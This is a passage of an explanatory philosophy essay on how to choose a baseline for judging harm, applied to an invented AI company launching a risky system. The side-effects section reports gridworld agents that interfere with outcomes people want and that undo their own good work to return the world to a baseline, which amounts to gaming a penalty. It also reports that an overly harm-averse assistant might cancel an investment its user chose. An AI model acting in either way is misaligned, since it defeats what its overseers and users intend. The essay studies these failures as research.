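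If nobody else would build, the launch raises the number of years she can expect but lowers her chance of surviving the day. If we may add up her interests, she gains 14 years overall. If we may not, the greater danger to her life remains a setback despite better medicine. Company A would then need to justify the launch, and could still use the expected gain to do so.

A could reply that both figures concern her interest in a long life, so adding them does not mix different interests. This reply is fair if we judge the launch *ex ante*, but it fails *ex post* if the system kills her, because she never receives the extra years. Perry's own view differs from both of these *ex ante* judgements. He denies that exposing someone to a risk harms them in itself, so he would not say that the launch harmed her merely by making her less likely to survive. If it killed her, he would say that it harmed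 her, whatever her prospects had been.

Because the historical account doesn't add up a person's interests, it can't settle which of two policies is better for her. If a policy improves her health but takes away her job, she has suffered a setback, but a legislature would still need to weigh her interests against each other and compare possible futures. Almost any major technology also sets back somebody's interests, so finding that AI development harms people in this sense would be only a first step towards showing that it should stop.

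### A cure that never arrives

Suppose that a law stops A from building, and a man with a fatal disease never receives the medicine that A's system would have made possible. His health gets worse, but the disease causes the decline. Perry would probably say that the man has missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed. Perry says this even about a patient whose condition improves less than it should have because her doctor was negligent. He is more inclined to see harm where someone prevents the body from healing itself, but a medicine that a company has yet to invent is not part of a patient's natural potential.

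Unruh gives the example of Ann, who prevents Bob from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket. Bob is no poorer than before, so Ann has not harmed him, but Unruh thinks that preventing a benefit is morally worse than not providing one. On this view, a government that forbids a company to develop a medicine may act worse than a company that chooses not to develop it, even if neither harms a healthy person who would have benefited. The dying man's case is less clear, because he is already in a harmed state and the law may prolong it.

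One way to argue that the missing cure makes the man worse off than before is to say that he has lost an option, as the model did when her kidnappers kept her from the pageant. This is plausible if the medicine already existed and he could have taken it. If nobody had developed it, the law is more like a decision to cancel the pageant. Perry is not sure that a chief executive who justifiably cancels the pageant for financial reasons harms a contestant who would have won.

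The other way is to follow Thomson and count the man's chance of a cure as part of how well off he was. A law that takes away this chance then makes him worse off as soon as it passes. But if nobody else would build, A's launch lowers the woman's chance of surviving the day from 100% to 90%. Anyone who counts the man's lost chance as a harm must count hers too, unless they set it against the longer life she can expect.

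## Other standards: doing nothing, doing one's duty, and being in a bad condition

The counterfactual account gives odd results when the agent would otherwise have done something unusually kind or cruel. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with kind words. If he had not spoken, he would have offered to take her out to eat, which would have made her happier still. On the counterfactual account, his kind words harmed her, which he finds absurd. He instead proposes the worse-than-nothing account, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. If he had done nothing to his friend, she would have stayed sad, so on this account his words benefited her.

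### Doing nothing to someone

In his paper on baselines, Immerman derives the account from three requirements. A good baseline should hold external factors constant, such as the patient's disease in Slow Decline, keep harm separate from obligation, and replace the act with something neutral. Someone who does good can still count as harming if the replacement is a kindness, and someone who does serious injury can count as a benefactor if it is a cruelty. For example, a man would count as a benefactor for choking a philosopher he would otherwise have dismembered.

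Immerman takes "neutral" to mean doing nothing to the person. Defining it as neither helpful nor harmful would make an account of harm circular. He admits that "doing nothing" needs interpreting, since two people in a room affect each other merely by breathing the same air. It might mean doing virtually nothing to someone, or neither harming nor benefiting them. He leaves the choice open, although the second reading would make the account circular again. He is more definite about the period to consider. If a boy knocks over his sister's Lego tower, we should ask how she would have fared if he had left her alone during that time.

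The verdict on company A in the invented case depends on how long we suppose A does nothing to the woman. If A does nothing to her today, it may still launch a safer system in ten years. If A never does anything to her, her prospects depend on whether someone else builds a system.

| What A refrains from | What happens instead | Her expected years | Effect of launching today (54 expected years) |
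|---|---|---|---|
| Today's launch | A launches a safer system in ten years, and nobody builds before then | 59 | Harm of 5 years |
| The whole project | Nobody ever builds | 40 | Benefit of 14 years |
| The whole project | B builds now | 52.8 | Benefit of 1.2 years |

Doing nothing is even harder to define for a company that has already released models. Immerman discusses a case in which Batman gives Robin some golf clubs and then takes them back. Robin ends up without clubs, just as he began, so Batman's conduct as a whole does not harm him. But taking the clubs back leaves Robin worse off than if Batman had let him keep them. Immerman thinks this explains why our intuitions about the case conflict. Similarly, if A withdraws a model that a patient uses to manage her diabetes, the withdrawal may harm her even though A's conduct as a whole does not.

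Now suppose that A's earlier models started a race, and that without them both companies would have waited ten years before building. If A does nothing today, the race continues and B builds, so today's launch benefits the woman by 1.2 years. If A had done nothing from the start, she could have expected 59 years, so A's conduct as a whole harms her by 5 years. Immerman acknowledges that it is unclear how being part of a harmful series affects a single act. A regulator deciding whether to allow today's launch should compare it with A doing nothing today, because the regulator cannot undo the earlier releases. Someone asking what A owes the public should also consider how the race began.

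A company might also deny that it did anything to the victim. Immerman imagines a park ranger who moves a dead tree off a path. A boulder later rolls down the path and hits someone. In his view, the ranger enabled the harm but did not do it. A company could say the same if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital. The defence is much weaker in the invented case, where A's own system kills the woman without anyone misusing it.

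*Against the Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm* (2023) grants that the account handles some cases better than the counterfactual account, but argues that it has implausible results in similar ones. Another reply, *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argues that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose a nurse gives a dying man a life-saving injection with one hand and spitefully pinches him with the other. He would have died if the nurse had done nothing, so the account does not count the pinch as a harm. Likewise, if A launched a safe medical system and a dangerous military one on the same day, the benefits of the medical system could keep the account from counting the damage done by the military one as harm.

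Immerman could reply that the nurse's conduct as a whole helped the man. It did, but the pinch still seems to have harmed him. To count the pinch as a harm, we have to compare what happened with the nurse giving the injection without the pinch. This is also the comparison used in the counterfactual account if the nurse would otherwise have given only the injection.

### Doing one's duty

One can also define neutral conduct morally. Immerman uses the term "moral minimum" for meeting one's obligations without going beyond them. Someone who ignores a stranger usually does the moral minimum, while someone who shoots the stranger does less and someone who gives him a kidney does more. An act harms a person on the duty baseline if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the agent had done the moral minimum.

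The duty baseline gives a natural verdict on neglect. Suppose a cruel owner neglects his dog and would otherwise have beaten it. On the counterfactual account, the neglect benefits the dog, and on the worse-than-nothing account it does no harm, because neglect is a way of doing nothing. On the duty baseline, the owner harms the dog because he was obliged to look after it. In *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who similarly holds that we can harm people by denying them what is due to them. Raz applies this to governments that fail to give citizens an adequate range of valuable options. If a government also owes its citizens protection from dangerous AI, it could harm them by failing to regulate.

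Whether company A harmed the woman depends on what A was obliged to do. Suppose A had a duty to run safety tests that would have cut the risk from 10% to 4% with almost no delay. With the tests, she could have expected 57.6 years, so launching without them harmed her by 3.6 years. If A's only duty was not to launch, and B would have launched anyway, A broke its duty but benefited her by 1.2 years. If A met all its obligations by launching as it did, the account seems to imply that A did not harm her even if the system killed her.

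Immerman gives a case that makes that last result hard to accept. A dog is about to attack a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock at it. The parent is obliged to throw the rock, so on the duty baseline the parent does not harm the dog by injuring it. Immerman thinks the parent clearly harmed the dog. He also notes that a police officer who says "I was just doing what I was supposed to" seems to be excusing a harm, whereas one who says "I didn't do anything to him" seems to be denying it.

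People can also break an obligation without harming anyone. If Immerman promises his spouse to do something nice for his in-laws and does a little less than he promised, he has still helped them. Because of cases like these, he requires a baseline to treat harm and obligation as independent. He can then say that neglect is very wrong without being a harm. An uncle who ignores his niece while she drowns does something terrible, but drowning her himself would be worse.

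The duty baseline also requires us to know what A should have done before we can tell whether it harmed anyone. If A's duty was not to harm the woman, the baseline is circular. The same difficulty affects the harm principle, which allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argues that defining harm in terms of welfare does not produce a plausible version of this principle, and then considers moral definitions. A legislature that used a moral definition would have to decide what AI companies owe the public before it could cite harm as a reason to restrict them.

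A defender can reply that many duties do not depend on a judgement about harm. If a statute requires safety tests, or a company has promised to run them, a court can establish what the company should have done and how the victim would have fared if the company had done it. The duty baseline is therefore useful for assessing compensation once we know that someone has broken a duty, but much less useful for deciding whether building the system was wrong.

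### The non-identity problem

The baselines discussed so far all face a problem when an act affects who will exist. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) describes a woman with a temporary condition. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits three months, she can conceive a child who can see. Most people think she should wait, and that conceiving now would be wrong because of its effect on the child.

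But a child she conceives later would be a different child because, as McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, he would develop from a different egg and sperm. If the woman conceives now, her blind child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so he is no worse off than he would have been. He has no earlier condition to compare with his present one. He also would not have existed if his mother had done nothing, or if she had met a duty to wait. The non-identity problem is the puzzle of how her choice can be wrong because of what it does to him.

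The same thing happens on a larger scale. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, imagines a society that adopts a lax policy on radioactive waste because it is more convenient. Generations later, children suffer burns from acid rain and adults die young of cancer. But the policy also changed which plants people built and which jobs they took, and so who met whom and when they had children. The victims would not have existed under a stricter policy.

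Advanced AI would probably affect who exists in the same way, since it could change where people work and when they start families. A girl born in 2070 might develop cancer because of pollution from a factory that AI systems run. If nobody had developed those systems, her parents would probably never have met, and she would not have been born. The original decision to develop AI therefore did not harm her, if we judge harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

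But if the factory's owners could have fitted a filter after she was born, their failure to do so left her worse off than she would have been. Tomlin's *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (2022) examines cases in which each of several acts makes someone worse off, although the acts taken together do not. Similarly, the girl might owe her existence to the AI industry's work as a whole, even though particular companies had made her life worse.

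Derek Parfit concludes that acts like adopting the lax waste policy are wrong for the impersonal reason that they make the world worse, though not worse for any particular person. Harman thinks this misses the obvious explanation that the policy gives people cancer.

### Being in a bad condition

Non-comparative accounts allow us to say that the policy harms the people who get cancer. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2014) describes a version on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad state. Harman makes the weaker claim that causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them. If pressed to define a bad state, she says it is one that is worse in some way than the normal healthy state of a member of one's species. This definition still involves a standard of comparison,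 but the standard does not depend on the person's past or on what else might have happened.

It follows that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting him open. Harman accepts this, and says the surgeon acts permissibly because the operation prevents a greater harm. She thinks this also explains why surgeons should operate only as a last resort.

In the invented case, A harms the woman if its system kills her, whatever her prospects were and whatever B would have done. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, holds that killing an innocent person is harmful and, other things being equal, wrong, even if someone else would have killed her immediately afterwards. If the system gives the woman better medicine and does not kill her, it has not harmed her. The years she could expect to gain matter only to whether A can justify the launch.

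Shiffrin identifies harm with a condition that conflicts severely with a person's will, or leaves a wide gap between her will and her life. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no will. Shiffrin replies to objections like this that we do call damage to plants and insects harm, but that her subject is a central kind of harm to individuals. Rabenberg doubts that this kind is more central than the kind mice suffer, since people usually consider death the worst harm of all and mice die too. He also observes that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud thwarts the child's will without harming her.

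Shiffrin objects that Harman defines a bad state only in terms of health. Many harms do not affect a person's health, and she doubts that this definition captures what is harmful about rape. The difference would matter if AI systems took control of society but kept everyone comfortable and in perfect health, because people who wanted to govern themselves could still be in a harmed state on Shiffrin's account.

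Rabenberg mainly objects that people can suffer harm without ending up in a bad condition, as when a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence. Similarly, an exceptional diagnostician might rely on AI until her skill became merely average. Harman can allow that such people suffer harm, because she does not claim her list is complete. But she would need a further condition to explain why, and the ones she suggests apply to people in bad states. Unruh's hybrid account handles these cases by also counting losses of wellbeing.

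Non-comparative accounts also seem to imply that someone who has only improved a bad situation has done harm. Harman considers a nearly blind patient with a fatty film over his retina. A surgeon removes some of the film, and the patient can now make out shapes and colours but not fine detail. His sight is still poor, but the surgeon has not harmed him. Harman replies that the surgeon made the patient's impairment milder but did not cause him to be impaired, because he already was.

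Rabenberg accepts this reply for some cases but describes one where it does not seem to work. A man has lost an arm, and a clumsy magician gives him a new one that often goes numb and hurts when he lifts it above his head. The magician has caused a new bad condition, so Harman seems committed to saying that he harmed the man. She could accept this, as she does for the appendix operation, and say that the new arm easily justifies the harm. That answer is reasonable for *pro tanto* harm, but it would be very strange to say that the magician harmed the man overall.

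### People born after advanced AI arrives

On Harman's view, the girl with cancer suffers harm even if she would not have existed without AI. Harman also denies that the developers can justify this harm by arguing that the benefit of a life worth living outweighs it, if refraining from the act would have given someone else a similar benefit. In Harman's example, different people will enjoy their lives if the society keeps its strict waste policy. The value of being alive is therefore no reason to prefer the lax policy, and the cancer is a strong reason against it.

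This argument applies less well to AI, because the benefits might not be similar. If AI cures most diseases, the people born after it arrives may have much better lives than the different people who would have been born without it, and developers can cite those benefits in their defence. Harman would still deny that a benefit justifies a harm merely by being larger, and she thinks that nothing could justify some harms, such as a year of total agony. Her argument is stronger against building AI quickly, because if a ten-year wait would bring later generations the same medicine with less danger, developers cannot use the medicine to justify the extra danger.

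Nobody knows whether developing AI would lead to more people or fewer. Harman argues that when we have no idea which of two choices would produce more people, we should give about equal weight to both possibilities. If the harmful choice would produce fewer people, it is wrong, because the alternative would benefit at least as many. She concludes that we should be cautious and avoid an act with about an even chance of being wrong.

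But restricting AI would also change who exists, and some of the people born as a result would have diseases that AI might have cured. Harman assumes that an act causes whatever would not have happened without it, so on her account the restriction causes these diseases too, because the people who have them would not otherwise have existed. Her account therefore implies that there is harm whether or not we restrict AI, and we still have to compare how serious the harms are and what might justify them.

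Harman thinks that harming people who exist whatever we do is slightly worse than harming people by creating them. Deafening a hearing child causes the deafness and also deprives the child of a life with hearing, whereas conceiving a deaf child only causes the deafness. Parfit compares two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases of a disability, one by treating pregnant women and the other by screening women before they conceive so that they can have different children later. He thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, but Harman thinks that treating pregnant women does more good. By the same reasoning, it would be somewhat worse for an AI system to disable a thousand people alive today than for the development of AI to lead to the birth of a thousand people with the same disability.

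Extinction raises a different question, because it would prevent many people from ever existing. Suppose an AI system kills everyone in 2060. It harms a child born in 2050, who dies at ten, on both the non-comparative and counterfactual accounts. A child who would have been conceived in 2061 never exists, so she feels no pain and has no life for the system to cut short. *Protecting the Unconceived*, a law review article, draws the same distinction between death, which can harm actual people, and never existing, which can neither harm anyone nor deny them benefits.

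Someone who thinks that losing all future generations would be the worst part of extinction therefore needs a reason that does not depend on harm to those generations. Parfit's impersonal explanation could provide one, because a world without people might be worse even if it is not worse for the people who never live. Another possible reason comes from Harman, who thinks that the good things in a future person's life give us some reason to bring that person into existence, although we harm nobody if we do not.

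## The view that the baseline has to be stipulated

The accounts described so far each propose a single test of harm for all cases. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is a mistake, because no fact singles out one baseline. On their view, "the launch harmed her" is incomplete without a baseline, just as "the station is ten miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. The speaker has to stipulate a default, which is the action or outcome that serves as the baseline. The claim can then be true or false.

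### When nothing settles what would have happened

One argument for this view starts from an objection to the counterfactual account, on which an event harms someone only if he would have been better off without it. According to LSE, Wingårdh argues that such accounts get most standard cases of harm wrong. He thinks that in most of these cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been better off. The account therefore implies that most ordinary victims suffer no harm. Wingårdh considers this objection more decisive than the familiar counterexamples, which concern special cases.

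Chance is one reason there might be no answer. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, a man would have been better off without a mugging only if he is better off in all the closest worlds where it does not happen. He gets home safely with his phone in nearly all of them, but if traffic depends partly on chance, a car hits him in a few, so it isn't true that he would have been better off. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, this problem affects every event. The counterfactual account, combined with the standard theory, then makes the value of any event for a person indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

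Ignoring very improbable worlds can give the wrong baseline, because what actually happens is sometimes very improbable too. Suppose a woman stubs her toe in the morning and wins the lottery in the evening. In the probable worlds where she doesn't stub her toe, she doesn't win either, so the stubbed toe would count as an enormous benefit.

A better reply is to compare average prospects. There may be no fact about whether the woman in the invented case would have survived company B's launch, but she would have had an 88% chance of surviving it. With this reply, we can still make *ex ante* judgements, but we can't say exactly what a particular victim lost.

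People often ask what would have happened if a particular AI company had never existed, and averages are less help with that question. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, identifies a general difficulty for theories that evaluate counterfactuals by altering part of a causal model. The "if" clause often doesn't specify what to alter.

Suppose that A's founders used to work at B. If they had never started A, they might have stayed and made B more careful, so that it built its system with an 8% risk. Or A's investors might have given their money to B, which would have hurried and built with a 15% risk. The woman could have expected 55.2 years in the first case and 51 in the second. With A's launch she can expect 54, so A's existence harms her by 1.2 years compared with the first case and benefits her by 3 compared with the second. If we weight the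 two cases by their probability, A's existence harms her if the chance that the founders would have stayed is above about 71%, and benefits her if it is lower. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a chance of 65% from one of 75%, and there may be no fact about what the chance is.

Wingårdh presents his argument as an objection to counterfactual accounts, not as a case for stipulation. But a defender of those accounts could respond by specifying which alternative course of events they are comparing with what happened.

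### Choosing an earlier date

The historical account avoids these questions but requires a date. For a single event, the natural choice is the moment just before it, and Zhou could use that date for his causal version of the account. But AI development is not a single event. An illustrator, for example, might earn £32,000 a year today (all figures here are invented).

| Date | What she earned then | Change since |
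|---|---|---|
| 2010, before deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, became widespread | £20,000 | £12,000 more |
| October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the first mass-market chatbot | £45,000 | £13,000 less |
| Yesterday | £32,000 | None |

An AI company could choose the first date and a union of illustrators the second. Counting only the changes that AI caused may not settle which date to use, because AI may also have caused part of the earlier rise, for example if recommendation algorithms brought her clients.

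Always using the day before each event as the baseline can hide a gradual loss. Suppose that 130 software updates each cost the illustrator £100 a year. Perry allows that a setback can be too slight to count as harm, so perhaps no single update harmed her, although together they cost her more than a quarter of her income. Early dates have a different problem, because a teenager born in 2011 had no condition in 2010 to compare with the present.

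A defender of historical baselines can say that the right date depends on the question. Someone judging yesterday's update should use the day before it, and someone judging the whole industry should use a date before the industry grew. This is sensible, but anyone who says "AI has made her worse off than before" still has to specify the date.

### Context and contrast

Norcross thinks all the basic facts about harm are comparative. In the formulation that *Some acts really harm* criticises, an act results in a worse world for someone than one alternative and a better world than another, and there is no further fact about whether it harms her. We can still call acts harmful in conversation, because the context usually makes one alternative the obvious comparison. On Norcross's view, the only basic facts about whether A's launch harms the woman are that it is worse for her than a ten-year wait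 and better for her than B's launch.

*Some acts really harm* argues that moral theorists can still classify some acts as harmful without naming an alternative. Well-known rules such as "first, do no harm" and the harm principle seem to need such a classification. A law could hardly forbid every act that is worse for someone than some alternative, since nearly every act is. Norcross could reply that a law can name the alternative, for example by forbidding any launch that leaves the public with worse prospects than a ten-year wait would.

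Context may also limit the speaker's choice of baseline more than the word "stipulate" suggests. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the counterfactual account's failures to its use of the same criterion for every act. If the situation determines which alternatives are relevant, as the question-centered account proposes, A's directors cannot make an alternative irrelevant just by leaving it out of a press release.

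Northcott's *Harm and Causation* analyses harm as causing someone to be worse off. It draws on recent work about causation to give a contrastive account, on which a complete causal claim has the form "one thing rather than another caused one result rather than another." For example, A's launching now rather than in ten years caused the woman to have 54 expected years rather than 59, which is a harm. A's launching rather than leaving it to B caused her to have 54 rather than 52.8, which is a benefit. Both claims are true, so two people who seem to contradict each other may only have left different alternatives unstated. But they can still disagree about which comparison matters morally, and stating the alternatives does not settle that.

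### Harm compared with a default action

Computer scientists have to make the comparison explicit because a program can't rely on a listener to supply it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a definition of harm for AI systems that uses structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that nothing else in the model affects, and the probabilities of those background factors. To find what would have happened if a doctor had acted differently, we keep the patient's background factors the same, change the doctor's action and solve the equations again.

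Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an AI system that compared only survival rates would rank them equally.

The model includes three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, half of whom would have recovered without treatment.

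Richens and colleagues measure harm by the following formula:

expected harm = average of max(0, wellbeing under the default − wellbeing under the act)

The average weights every combination of background factors by its probability. Taking the larger of zero and the loss keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Reversing the subtraction gives the expected benefit. With survival counted as 1, death as 0 and no treatment as the default, the results for 100 patients are as follows.

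| | Survive | Survive only because of the treatment (benefit) | Die only because of the treatment (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 patients, the rise in survival from 50 to 80. Richens and colleagues prove that the two are always equal. An AI system that maximises average wellbeing therefore ranks the treatments equally, but one that gives extra weight to harm will choose treatment 1.

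The figure of 10 depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of robustness. If every allergic patient were too weak to recover untreated, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if they were all robust, it would harm 20. A clinical trial would produce the same survival rates in each case. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot identify such quantities without a causal model, so the formula can be no more reliable than that model.

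The result also depends on the default. If the default is treatment 1, then treatment 2 harms 16 patients, because 16 of the 20 with the allergy would have survived treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, then treatment 1 also harms 16, although it harms nobody compared with no treatment.

Richens and colleagues leave this choice to whoever asks the question. They note that we can't say whether a drug is effective until we know whether it is being compared with a placebo or another drug, and they call the ability to choose "a feature rather than a fault". In their examples, if a passing bystander does not treat a patient who then dies, the default is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm. If a doctor does nothing when the guidelines require treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, so the doctor's inaction was harmful. But if a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2,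 and the patient dies of the allergy, the default is again no treatment, because the question seems to be about what the drug did. These choices are reasonable, but each depends on a judgement about the case that is not part of the formula.

The table uses the same method to give more detail about company A. This assumes that whether A's system would kill the woman is independent of whether the alternative would kill her.

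| Default | Expected harm of A's launch | Expected benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds | 4 years | 18 years | 14 years |
| B builds now | 5.3 years | 6.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Both wait ten years | 5.9 years | 0.9 years | −5 years |

In the first row, she has a 10% chance of losing 40 years and a 90% chance of gaining 20. The simple counterfactual formula gives only the last column, where A's launch is clearly better for her than nobody building. Someone who weighted a year of harm more than 4.5 times as heavily as a year of benefit would still oppose the launch. The second row depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If B's system would have killed her in every case where A's does, the expected harm falls to zero and the expected benefit to 1.2 years.

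### Harm compared with a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, stipulate a level of wellbeing, which they call the default utility, instead of an action. On their definition, an act harms someone if she ends up below that level and the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused her to have this outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation is more complex than asking what would have happened otherwise, mainly to handle preemption.

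One of their examples is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is the waiter's income with the tip, so the customer harms him. In European countries where waiters don't expect tips, the default is his income without a tip, so the customer does him no harm. The two cases have the same causal structure and can involve the same amount of money.

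Beckers and colleagues do not give a general method for choosing the default. Like Richens and colleagues, they see possible disagreement over the default as an advantage, because it lets them say exactly what people disagree about. For instance, two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may do so only because they set different defaults. In another example, a hospital uses an AI system that is more accurate overall than doctors at reading brain scans. The system misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. His family compares his death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital might argue that its policy was the best one available, and that only outcomes that could have occurred under it are relevant.

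People can also disagree about which options were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. The manufacturer assumes a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures the passenger, Bob, less than hitting the vehicle would have. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car had a third option and therefore strictly harmed him. A similar disagreement arises when an AI company says it had to choose between launching and letting a rival launch, and its critics say it could have negotiated a delay.

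The two teams criticise each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them counts as doing no harm, even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be the recommended action. When the doctor's action is also the default, a result of zero means only that the action is no worse than itself.

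Their own counterexample seems harder to answer. Bob has one dollar, Alice steals money from him, and a colleague takes pity and gives him the same amount. If the default is one dollar, Bob is not below it, so Alice did not harm him. To avoid this result, we would have to raise the default by the amount Alice stole, but a default should not depend on the act we are using it to judge. The same problem would arise if an AI company destroyed a man's livelihood and the state then compensated him in full. If the default were his old income, the company would not have harmed him.

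### Baselines for an AI system's side effects

The choice of default matters more when an AI system uses it to decide what to do. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and her AI assistant can change or cancel the investment, which will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. They measure harm against leaving the investment alone. If the default were instead to cancel it and give Alice her $80 back, leaving it alone would harm her whenever it returned less than $80, about 42% of the time. A very harm-averse assistant might then cancel an investment that Alice had chosen herself.

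Researchers at DeepMind had already found that a badly chosen baseline can make an AI system behave strangely. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to stop AI systems from doing needless damage during a task, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Designers can't list everything a system should leave intact, so the researchers subtracted a larger penalty from the system's reward the more the current state of the world differed from a baseline state. They tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares.

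Their first baseline was the starting state, which resembles the earlier condition in the historical account. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The system only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. But eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the system takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A regulator who treated every change from the world of 2022 as damage would have a similar motive to prevent changes that people want.

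The second baseline was inaction, the state the world would be in if the system had done nothing from the start. This removes the incentive to interfere, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another gridworld, the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The system collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to return the world to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A medical system with the same baseline might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then let him die of something else.

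The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with what would have happened if the system had done nothing instead of its most recent action. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there brings no further penalty, so the system has no reason to put it back. But a direct comparison misses delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the system is never penalized for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by projecting both states forward, as if the system did nothing from then on, and comparing the two futures. A regulator who judges an AI company one release at a time needs a similar projection, or will miss any danger that appears only after later releases.

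With these projections, stepwise inaction avoided both problems in the gridworlds, although the results also depended on how the researchers measured departures from the baseline. One measure gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim a complete solution, and they note that inaction can be defined in several ways, such as switching the system off for one step or never deploying it. The choice could matter a lot outside a gridworld. If inaction meant switching off a system driving a car on a motorway, the baseline would be a crash, and even dangerous driving would look good by comparison.

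### Choosing the default that acquits you

One objection to stipulation is that it lets each side choose the default that supports its case. Company A will choose B's launch, a campaigner against A will choose a ten-year wait, and each will be right by their own standard. A burglar could even say that he would otherwise have burned the house down, so stealing the television was a benefit. If anyone can escape a charge of harm this way, showing that an act is harmful no longer puts any pressure on the agent to defend it.

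Defenders can reply that people already choose defaults, usually without saying so, and that stating them makes the choice visible. Beckers and colleagues argue that a debate about harm cannot begin until participants are explicit about the causal structure. If A states that its default is B's launch, others can check whether B had the computer chips and whether its system was more dangerous, and they can ask why B's plans should excuse A.

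Anyone who states a default must also use it consistently. If A says that B would have built the system anyway, A can claim to have given the woman 1.2 expected years, but not 14, because B's system would have brought the same medicine. A campaigner who takes the ten-year wait as the default must accept that a permanent ban would harm the woman by depriving her of 19 expected years, since she could expect 59 years after the wait but only 40 if nobody ever built the system.

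This reply works only if the default is visible, and it may not be when an AI system makes the decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, model AI systems as choosing actions using an internal causal model of the world. They report that observers cannot work out from a system's behaviour alone how harmful the system takes its decisions to be. Developers who train a system to avoid harm should therefore record which default they used, since others may not be able to infer it by watching the system.

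Stating a default openly is also not enough to make it acceptable, since the burglar does this and his default is still absurd. We could reject it using Immerman's requirement that the baseline replace the act with something neutral, or on the moral ground that people should not benefit from their own threats. Either way, we need a reason to prefer one default to another, and the stipulation view does not provide one.

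## Whether a company harms anyone if a rival would have built the same system

Defenders of AI companies often argue that a company building frontier AI leaves nobody worse off, because others would continue if it stopped. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic in 2025 despite thinking that the technology it is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He does not think that better medicine or a richer economy currently justifies that risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) appeal to the possibility that someone else would otherwise build it. He adds that people can misuse this idea, for instance if they mainly want to be involved.

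Carlsmith prefers the present AI industry to one without Anthropic. A frontier company can study the most capable models, set an example for its competitors and share evidence of danger with governments, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He is less sure than he would like to be that this outweighs its contribution to the AI race. He notes that the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic making sacrifices that would cripple its business.

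In online debates about Anthropic, people have put numbers on the argument. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds advanced AI and 30% if another company does. But Anthropic halves the risk only if its success stops the other company from building. The invented case makes the same assumption, since B builds only if A abstains. Suppose instead that B launches on the same day whatever A does, and that the two dangers are independent. The woman's chance of surviving both launches is 0.9 × 0.88, or 79.2%, so she can expect about 47.5 years, compared with 52.8 if only B launches. A's launch then harms her by about 5.3 years. A therefore has to show that its system would replace B's, not just that B is willing to build one.

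### Two fires and one house

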